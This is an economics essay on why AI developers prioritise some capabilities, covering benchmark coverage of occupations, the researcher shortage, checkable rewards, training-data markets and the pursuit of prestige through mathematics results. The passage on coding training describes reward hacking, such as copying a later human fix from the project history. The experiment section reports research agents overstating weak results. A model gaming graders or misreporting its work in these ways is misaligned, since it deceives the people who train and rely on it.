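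Developers rarely publish how they divide their research among occupations, but many of the benchmarks that they and academic researchers use are public. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job. The benchmarks all require an agent to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include at least some tasks that resemble real work.

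Mapping every task would have been expensive, so the study used a sample of 10,288, usually taking 300 from each of the larger benchmarks. Sampling also keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. One of them, a simulated shopping site, has 12,251 mostly similar tasks. A language model read each sampled task and matched it to occupations and skills. On a random selection of 90 examples, the model's matches and those of two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

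Computer and mathematical work, chiefly programming, dominates the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put its share of US employment at 7.6%. Here is how three other well-paid fields compare:

| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Pay is a poor guide to benchmark effort at both ends of the pay scale. We could learn little about wages from low effort on roofing, because an AI system without a body can't repair a roof. But most of what managers and lawyers do takes place on a computer, at least by the classification that Wang and colleagues used, in which a language model labelled each task as digital or physical. Management still has very few benchmarks, even though it ranks high on their measure of the wage bill, which is median pay multiplied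 by employment. Personal care, which is poorly paid, also gets little attention.

AI benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by the skill's importance to it. Few benchmarks test dealing with other people, although most jobs require it.

Management is a useful test case because wages and market size give developers a reason to build for it early, while the other forces don't. The benchmarks suggest that wages and market size have mattered less. Wang and colleagues think researchers have chosen tasks that are convenient to specify and easy to verify, which makes ease of checking the main rival explanation. Familiarity is probably part of that convenience, because computer scientists write most of these benchmarks and can judge software better than building plans or contracts.

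The wage-bill account could still hold if the market for programming is much larger than programmers' pay suggests. Software can do part of almost any office job, so an agent that writes good software might eventually help a manager or lawyer. Wang and colleagues accept that work on programming may speed up other kinds of work. If developers expect this, they could be following wages indirectly, and the lack of management benchmarks would be less surprising. But an agent can be good at programming in general without knowing which employee to promote, or whether a contract exposes a client to a lawsuit.

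A company pays its managers partly to take responsibility and to have authority over other people, so an agent that wrote all of a manager's emails and budgets might save only a small part of the salary. Managers also often decide which AI tools a company buys, and they may prefer tools that replace somebody else. The theory could still hold in a more complicated version, in which employers pay for AI to do only the part of a job that they are willing to hand over. This version is harder to test, because nobody has measured that part for 1,016 occupations.

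The more serious limitation is that public benchmarks are only a proxy for private research, and academics have different incentives from companies. A company can hire lawyers to write and grade training tasks without telling anyone, and management might make up much more than 1.4% of its work. A small piece of evidence for this is that GDPval, which OpenAI built with professionals from many fields, had the broadest coverage of occupations and skills of any benchmark in the collection, although it has only 220 tasks. A developer with customers in many industries may well look beyond programming sooner than a university department does.

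The benchmarks are good evidence that wages don't determine what AI researchers publish tests for, but weaker evidence about what developers spend on each occupation. Still, developers train agents on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks and compete for the best scores, so the gap probably isn't limited to academic research.

### The shortage of AI researchers

AI developers have a labour shortage of their own. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports, from the company's updated prospectus, that Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the annual figure is almost $1.3 million. The $1.7 billion total for the quarter implies about 5,300 employees. The average covers all staff, including lawyers and salespeople, so it doesn't show what a typical researcher is paid.

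Competition among AI companies has pushed yearly pay for the most sought-after specialists into seven figures. Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a package worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year. A company that can't reliably keep its best people even with such high pay has a reason besides cost to want AI that can do some of their work. Anthropic lists failure to retain key staff among the risks to its investors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), but most companies include this warning in a prospectus, so the high pay is better evidence of a shortage.

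Automating AI research benefits a developer in two ways. It reduces the need for expensive staff, as automating any other job would, and it speeds up the work that produces the developer's next products. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each costing $1.3 million a year, and builds a system that can do a quarter of their work. The company could employ 250 fewer people and save about $325 million a year, or it could keep everyone and do as much research as 1,333 people could before. If the additional research improves the system itself, the company benefits again in the next round of research.

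The saving on wages is probably the smaller of these benefits. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). That is more than five times its entire monthly staff bill in the third quarter, and SpaceX is only one of its suppliers. A system that chose better experiments could therefore save more on chips than on salaries. Computing also limits how much the company would gain from automated researchers, since 1,333 people's worth of ideas is of little use if there are only enough chips to test 1,000 people's worth. Researchers and chips are poor substitutes in this case, so automating research makes chips more valuable.

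This also explains why such a small workforce can attract so much research. A developer can use its research system internally instead of selling it, and even a modest improvement then affects the whole business. A product sold to only 5,300 people would normally be a poor investment. By Fried's account, Anthropic earned $6.6 million per employee, close to the $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia, which had the highest figure of ten large technology and media companies. Anthropic has few employees for a company of its size, so a shortage of them can hold back a great deal of business.

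Anthropic appears to treat automated AI research as central to its plans. On 26 October it filed the prospectus for its sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After reading it, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In his summary, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

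Anthropic had used the same phrase a few months earlier in *When AI builds itself*. Its timeline includes "Closing the loop" as a possible future stage, dated only "20XX?", when agents "could become capable enough to build and train models". The earlier stages run from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for people to copy, through agents that edited whole files, to present systems that can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

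Acemoglu's condition suggests that the shortage of researchers becomes a stronger motive as AI moves from suggesting code to running experiments. A chatbot that suggests a few lines of code is useful only to someone who knows what to do with them, so a company with more engineers gains more from it. An agent that can run an experiment alone is most valuable to a company with too few people to run it. Current pay doesn't show how far this change has gone. Very high pay might mean that AI still makes researchers more valuable, but wages can also keep rising while new technology reduces the value of an extra worker, because earlier advances have already raised them.

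Mowshowitz, however, reports that the reason is competition, which would remain even if researchers were cheap and plentiful. A company benefits from improving its models faster than its rivals, regardless of what it pays its staff. OpenAI's chief scientist has written that the company also prioritises automating AI research, and it too has strong competitors. Competition and the need to save on scarce, expensive labour are hard to separate as motives because the same companies are competing for the same few researchers. A company with plenty of researchers and few rivals would be a better test, but no leading developer fits that description.

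Automating AI research would probably speed up some directions more than others. An AI system can run thousands of software experiments overnight, but not thousands of trials with real robots or real management decisions. Automation should therefore extend the lead of capabilities that developers can test entirely on a computer. If it instead made every kind of AI research twice as productive, all capabilities would arrive sooner, but their order might stay the same.

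### How much wages leave unexplained

The older studies and the AI benchmarks are compatible, although they give very different impressions of how much wages matter. San compared crops before and after a change in the supply of workers, when the difficulty of inventing a harvester had hardly changed, whereas Wang and colleagues compared occupations, where research may be far harder for some than for others. Wages can strongly affect how much effort goes into one kind of machine and still do little to explain why another kind gets almost none.

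If AI research responded to wages as strongly as automation patents did, a 1% rise in pay would bring 2% to 4% more effort. Raising management from 1.4% of benchmark examples to 7% would require five times the effort, so managers' pay would need to rise by about 50% if the response were 4%, or about 124% if it were 2%. The comparison is loose because it applies a finding about patents and factory workers to benchmark tasks and managers. But managers are already well paid, so it seems unlikely that AI researchers have neglected their work because their pay is too low.

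Labour scarcity therefore explains how developers approach a kind of work better than it explains which kind they choose. It gives them a reason to turn coding assistants into agents that need less supervision, and it is plausibly part of why they want to automate their own research. It can't explain why lawyers, who are expensive and work mostly on computers, appear in only 0.3% of the examples.

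## Data and answers that can be checked

A developer that wants to train a model on legal work can easily find contracts and court judgments. Records of how a lawyer chose between two strategies are much rarer, and no program can tell whether the choice was right. In the model of directed technical change, both problems lower η, the amount of progress that a unit of research produces.

Pretraining lets a developer make progress, with little extra work, on anything people have already written down in bulk. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, often with its tests, error reports and arguments about how to fix it, so models had a head start in coding before anyone had built a grader for it. Abundant text also explains why models write fluent prose, although nobody can score an essay reliably. Models start further behind on work that leaves few written records, such as calming an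 angry customer.

Reinforcement learning depends less on existing material, but it needs suitable tasks and a reliable way to score attempts at them. When OpenAI used it to turn GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains came in domains where answers can be checked, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### One coding task, from attempt to update

A training task for coding often starts with a past version of a real software project that contains a known bug. The developer supplies a description of the bug, tests that fail because of it, and a simulated computer on which the model can open files and run commands. People in the industry call this simulated computer an environment. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about how the industry builds and uses environments.

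The model tries to fix the bug perhaps 64 times, each time from the same starting point. A program runs the tests on each attempt. An attempt scores 1 if the failing tests pass and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts succeed. Under GRPO, which compares each score with the group's average, each success gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, and the model moves on to another task.

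This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% chance on each attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, so the model learns nothing from most of the computing on that task. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

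Even in coding, the grader can be wrong. A model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might find a human programmer's later fix in the project's history and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. The tests may also be faulty. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4%. Even a fix that passes every test can be badly designed.

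Now suppose the task is to advise a furniture maker on whether to open a factory in Poland. The model can write 64 memos as easily as it can write 64 repairs, but the company can follow only one of them. The result will take years, and a recession could make a good decision turn out badly. A developer could use old decisions instead, but their outcomes may be in the model's training data, and nobody knows what would have happened if the companies had chosen differently.

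Experts could grade the memos. Recruiters for AI developers now offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If a strategy expert cost the same and spent half an hour on each memo, grading one round of 64 would cost $12,800. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that the computing for a round of that size might cost $480, assuming each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at $15 per million. Grading would therefore cost about 27 times as much as computing.

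A cheaper method is to pay the expert once to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and use another AI model to grade every attempt against it. The model being trained learns to satisfy the rubric. This helps if its answers usually fail by leaving something out, but a memo can cover exchange rates, labour law and every competitor and still recommend the wrong country.

### Checkability as a prediction

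In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this difference into a general claim. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A new diet is the reverse, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions, which separate the bug from the factory quite sharply:

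| Wei's condition | Repairing a bug | Advising on a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Mostly | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, by running tests | No, results take years |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | No, the company can follow only one |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes, if the tests are thorough | No, luck affects the result |
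| Solutions are easy to rank | Partly, since tests mostly pass or fail | Experts can rank them but may disagree |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to mark, and good tests do much the same for code. Developers therefore partly determine how checkable a task is, and they will do more of this work where they expect it to be worthwhile.

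As evidence, Wei observes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports the law less than it seems to, because by his own account a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular, so few well-known tests could have disproved the law. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared with the US labour market may have the same bias.

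Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives a timeline only for tasks that meet all five conditions, which he expects AI to solve within a few years. A computer can check a formal proof of a famous conjecture very quickly, but this doesn't help with training until the model has some chance of finding a proof, either from pretraining or from practice on easier problems. The law is therefore better at explaining why coding came before strategic advice than at predicting the order of two tasks that are both easy to check. To predict that order, we would also need to know how often current models succeed at each task and how much developers want it solved.

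### What Chinese police cameras did for commercial software

Testing whether data steers innovation is hard, because firms collect data on whatever they already plan to build. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best causal evidence. It studies facial recognition firms in China, whose access to data varied for reasons other than what they planned to build. Chinese police forces and other public security agencies hire private firms to analyse surveillance video. A firm with such a contract can get footage it couldn't buy elsewhere, and it may be able to use the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as a system for tracking shoppers.

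Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had all won a first contract from a public security agency, because comparing firms with and without contracts would mix up the effect of data with the effects of money, reputation and political connections. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then looked at how each firm's software releases changed after the contract. Since both groups had won public security contracts, the difference between them should mostly reflect the data.

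Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than expected from the comparison, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The benefit of the data evidently outweighed any loss of engineers from commercial software to government work.

The agencies did not assign contracts at random. Firms that won the data-rich ones were older on average and had already released more software, 27 products compared with 21. Beraja and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between firms and found no difference in the trend of releases before the contracts. The result also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might be most valuable, and when they adjusted for the contract's value and the area's wealth.

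The measurements are rougher than the design. Cameras per person is a proxy for the amount of footage each firm received, which nobody observed. The count of releases includes both good and bad products, although counting only major releases gave similar results. A neural network sorted the software by type of customer, with a median accuracy of 72%. The estimate of 1.9 products is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9.

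Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years, after adjustment for general trends, so more data was not the main reason that these firms grew. But the two groups differed only in whether camera density was above or below the median, and the gap between code and legal strategy is surely much larger. In their 2021 working paper, Beraja and colleagues put the same mechanism into a model of directed technical change. They concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth by accident, while distorting innovation and diverting resources from other uses.

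All of this evidence concerns the amount of data. Checking whether a system has matched the right face is fairly easy in both groups of prefectures, so we can't use the study to estimate how much faster a technology advances when checking becomes easier.

### Buying tasks and graders

AI developers buy a lot of data, so the data that already exists doesn't determine the order of capabilities on its own. Since 2025, many of their purchases have been training environments, including working copies of familiar websites and programs. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a model uses a copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. In another, it builds a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program compares the result with a reference answer.

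A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

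Most of the early environments were for mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, while demand for mathematics might be shrinking because mathematical tasks transfer less well to other abilities. One founder of an environment company said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Developers apparently look for tasks that are both. In the economic model these are separate factors, since value determines the return to an invention and ease of measurement affects the cost of finding it.

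Much of the money goes to the people who train and test models. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*). Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In July it bought Deeptune to build training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026), though that figure covers much more than environments.

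In China, developers also buy records of ordinary work. Huxiu reports that a single record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a workplace task for about 10,000 yuan. When the founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at the AI developer DeepSeek where models were heading, the friend suggested that he sell his data instead.

The supply of data therefore partly follows demand, which makes η harder to separate from wages and revenue. Because lawyers are expensive, an AI that could do legal work would be valuable, which gives developers a reason to pay lawyers to write training tasks. Legal AI might have started late because data was scarce, and might then catch up because lawyers' wages are high. A study that measured only the data available in 2026 would overstate how much that data affected later progress.

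Erdil and colleagues argue that developers will have to spend more on each task as training grows. They estimate that a task uses about $2,400 of computing if a developer reuses it five times, so buying a bad task to save a few hundred dollars would waste most of that computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their forecast of a few thousand dollars per task is also above most prices that Barber and Denain later reported. The reasoning is still plausible, and it implies that cheaper computing would increase demand for carefully made tasks in difficult fields.

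However, spending money doesn't produce good tasks quickly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure that they hadn't used an AI to do it. Huxiu describes Chinese developers blacklisting suppliers after finding their data in disorder. For some tasks, developers also can't buy an answer that is known to be correct. A developer can pay a hundred managers to judge a reorganisation plan, but their opinions won't establish whether it would have worked.

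### Robots

Robotics is a test of how far demand can overcome a shortage of data. People have put billions of pages of text online, but almost nobody has recorded the forces their fingers apply as they fold a shirt.

Unlike strategic advice, many physical tasks are easy to check. A camera can confirm that a box is on the right shelf. But robotics developers lack a quick and easy way to make many attempts. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, 64 attempts take one robot more than two hours, and somebody has to crumple the shirt after each one. A coding agent can make all 64 attempts at once on rented chips. According to Wei, speed of iteration is the reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. The short version of his law therefore needs correcting, since a task can have a clear right answer and still be slow to learn.

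Developers can get around the shortage in several ways. They can have people steer robots by remote control and record the movements, which gives realistic data but takes human time. They can use video of people at work, which is plentiful but doesn't show how hard they are gripping. Or they can let thousands of simulated robots practise at once, which makes robotics more like coding, provided that the simulation is accurate enough for the skill to carry over to real robots. OpenAI's former video team now works on simulation for robotics and may supply this kind of practice.

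Faster progress in robotics could also come from better hardware, or from planning skills that general-purpose models learned from text. A good test would compare robots with the same hardware but different training data. If the shortage of data is holding robots back, those that practise in a good simulation should outperform the others on the tasks it covers, but gain much less on handling cloth or food, which are hard to simulate.

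### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, where deciding what would count as a good answer is part of the work. The advantage of checkable tasks should eventually shrink, however, if developers can buy graders for more and more kinds of work.

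Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kirgis's team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

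The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

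Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, although scores this low are unlikely to come from bias alone. Kirgis and colleagues measured performance at only one time, which is a bigger problem for the claim of a growing chasm. Their experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it can't show whether the gap was wider or narrower a year earlier.

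Stronger models also fell short in later tests. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees on real tasks from its own work. The evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

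Models could be getting better at open-ended tasks even while the gap between these and checkable tasks grows. Suppose the longest checkable task a model can do doubles in length every four months, and the longest open-ended task every eight. After a year, the model can do checkable tasks 8 times as long and open-ended tasks 2.8 times as long, so the ratio between the two lengths has nearly tripled. We therefore need both rates of improvement to test the claim by Kapoor and colleagues, and we can't get either from a low score on open-ended work.

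In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) comes closer to comparing rates. He compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from how each company defines a task. The trend is more informative, as Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than projected from benchmarks. This favours Kapoor and colleagues' view, but it covers one company for four months, and work inside an AI company includes many checkable tasks.

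Better graders could still narrow the gap. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If an AI can already recognise weak papers, developers have part of what they need to train another AI to write better ones. But the reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, so it is unclear whether they could recognise a good paper.

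## Prestige and competition for recognition

A task with a clear right answer is good for training, and it lets everyone see who solved it first. Scientists care a lot about being first because, under the priority rule, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever announces it first, even if a rival was only a month behind. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, trace this account to the sociologist Robert Merton, who described it in 1957. They add that credit builds a scientist's reputation, which brings grants, promotions and prizes.

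Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, analyzed these rewards in economic terms. While a company can profit from a process it keeps secret, researchers have to disclose a theorem to get credit for it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) therefore treat the priority rule as an incentive to disclose.

The rule also affects which problems people choose. To get credit, a scientist needs others to agree that the problem mattered and that she has solved it. People already agree that a famous problem matters, and if it is stated exactly, they can agree on what would count as a solution. It is harder to get credit for explaining why large organisations make bad decisions, because people can argue forever about whether anyone has answered the question. We would therefore expect more effort to go into problems with a clear test for success.

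Competition for recognition may draw too much effort to famous problems. Suppose that solving a famous problem brings 100 units of credit and solving an obscure one brings 10. If only the winner gets credit and every team has an equal chance, teams will keep joining the famous problem until ten are working on it, though the tenth may add very little. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes for the benefit of society. That defence is weaker for a contest problem, since whoever set it already knows the answer.

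Losing a race is also less damaging than in the example. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that structural biology teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If two equal teams compete and the loser gets 79 citations for the winner's 100, each can expect about 90, compared with 50 if the winner took everything. This makes joining a crowded race safer, but gives each team less reason to hurry.

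### What racing does to quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used these scores to separate the quality of the work from the importance of the topic. They estimated each protein's potential from facts known before the research started, such as how many papers already discussed the protein.

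Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Researchers were 60% more likely to be racing one another on the high-potential proteins. They finished the structures of these proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Hill and Stein's explanation is that extra time improves a structure but increases the risk that a rival will publish first.

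Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, since important proteins might be harder to work on, and the results changed very little. They also looked at federally funded groups that aimed to cover many kinds of protein and cared less about being first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in these groups, as it should be if competition is partly responsible. Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality, but improving a structure generally takes a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

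AI developers who race for a high score are more likely to cut back on work that the ranking doesn't measure, such as safety testing, than on work that raises the score. This is a guess based on structural biology, a very different field, but the consequences could be worse in AI. A later team can replace a poor protein structure, whereas a rushed AI system may do damage before anyone corrects it.

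### Fame as a reward and fame as advertising

AI developers compete publicly on benchmarks and in contests, and a high rank can help them recruit researchers, win customers and raise money. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three OpenAI researchers, the interviewer, Sonya Huang, recalled that when Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to investors at Sequoia in 2021, his slides included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

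Fame that impresses investors is a form of advertising, and its value is already part of expected profit in the theory of directed technical change. Prestige is a separate motive only if people want it for its own sake and will give up money to get it. A company that competes for publicity should lose interest in a contest once investors stop being impressed, while a researcher who wants the recognition itself may keep competing.

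Some scientists give up money for the kind of work they want. The economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers, and found that offers with more freedom to do science came with lower pay. He had to compare offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. The pattern also held for jobs outside universities.

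Scientists may want to publish for several reasons. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less pay to give it up than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. Some of what looks like a desire for recognition is therefore a desire for future pay, which an employer can satisfy by paying more now.

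There is much less evidence about AI researchers. In the Sequoia interview, Noam Brown said that OpenAI lets researchers pursue work they consider impactful, and that his colleague Alexander Wei got to try his idea for the olympiad even though many others doubted it. Where researchers have this much freedom, their wish for recognition can influence what a company builds, even if its managers care only about profit.

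### From the olympiad to unsolved problems

Mathematics is a useful test of the influence of prestige because it brings in little money directly. OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 35 points out of 42. Only Google had officially entered. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems and published its results on 19 July, two days before Google, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison that his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked AI developers to let experts verify the results and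 let the students have their acclaim first. Competition for credit is a more plausible reason for OpenAI's timing than sales, which a two-day lead could hardly have affected, since OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give mathematicians access to its model.

The medals also got more attention than they deserved as evidence. Epoch AI pointed out that AI systems were already performing at about this level, and that Google's system had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad that May.

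A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social media app RedNote), announced that their AI models had earned perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote with doing it first. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that an American investor gave the problems to four other AI systems, which all got full marks. A social media company has little direct use for olympiad proofs, so Xiaohongshu probably entered for publicity, to test a general-purpose model, or both.

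A contest can't rank systems that all get full marks, so developers turned to problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI was plainly also using mathematics to advertise a product. The ten results in *Ten advances* came from Astra, which OpenAI called "our next major model". When OpenAI released Astra in September, it again drew attention to new results on old problems, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

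On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another model, which it had not released. In September the same model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof addressed one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Alexander Wei had called "still very far away" in the 2025 interview. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results and OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them.

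*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider these corrections normal for research at this level. By that standard, there is little sign that racing lowered the quality of the mathematics.

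The project was also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. This excludes the cost of training the model, but that training also produced many other abilities. Even a small desire for recognition could justify spending this much, so the project does not show that prestige can move a large share of a developer's resources. OpenAI gave up Sora, despite its fame, when it wanted the compute for other work.

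### Why developers work on mathematics

Developers might also work on mathematics because they can check the answers. OpenAI gave this reason in May 2026, calling mathematics a "particularly clear testbed" for reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). But advanced proofs have not always been easy to check. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad team chose to write proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean and hired former medallists to grade them, three for each proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

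By August, OpenAI's model could translate its own arguments into the proof-checking language Lean. Mathematics had become easier to check partly because developers had worked on it. Ease of checking still explains much of why they chose mathematics, because experts can usually agree eventually on whether a proof works.

Developers most often say the skill is useful elsewhere. Alexander Wei said his team wanted better general methods of reinforcement learning, especially for tasks that are hard to verify, and was not trying to excel at competition maths for its own sake. OpenAI said in May that the ability to keep a long argument coherent would also help in biology, engineering, medicine and, above all, AI research.

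Barber and Denain's interviews, by contrast, suggest that mathematical training tasks transfer less well than others. Both accounts could be true, because a training method invented for mathematics might work well on legal questions even if practising mathematics does little to improve a model's legal advice.

These stated reasons deserve some scepticism, because few companies would admit to wanting fame. But OpenAI put automating AI research ahead of mathematics, which partly supports them, since a company that wanted mathematical prestige above all would have done the opposite.

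Models probably became good at mathematics mostly because answers are easy to check and developers hoped the skill would transfer to other tasks. Prestige better explains what developers then did with this ability, such as choosing famous problems and hurrying to announce results. A fairer test of prestige would compare progress on famous theorems with progress on a task that is just as easy to check but much less famous, such as proving that ordinary software meets its specification. If prestige matters little, AI should have improved about as quickly at both, after allowing for differences in data and demand.

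Developers have also received credit while disclosing less than the priority rule normally demands. OpenAI published its proofs, so mathematicians can use them, but it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A week earlier, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI developers had asked developers to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Constantin quotes the group's warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".
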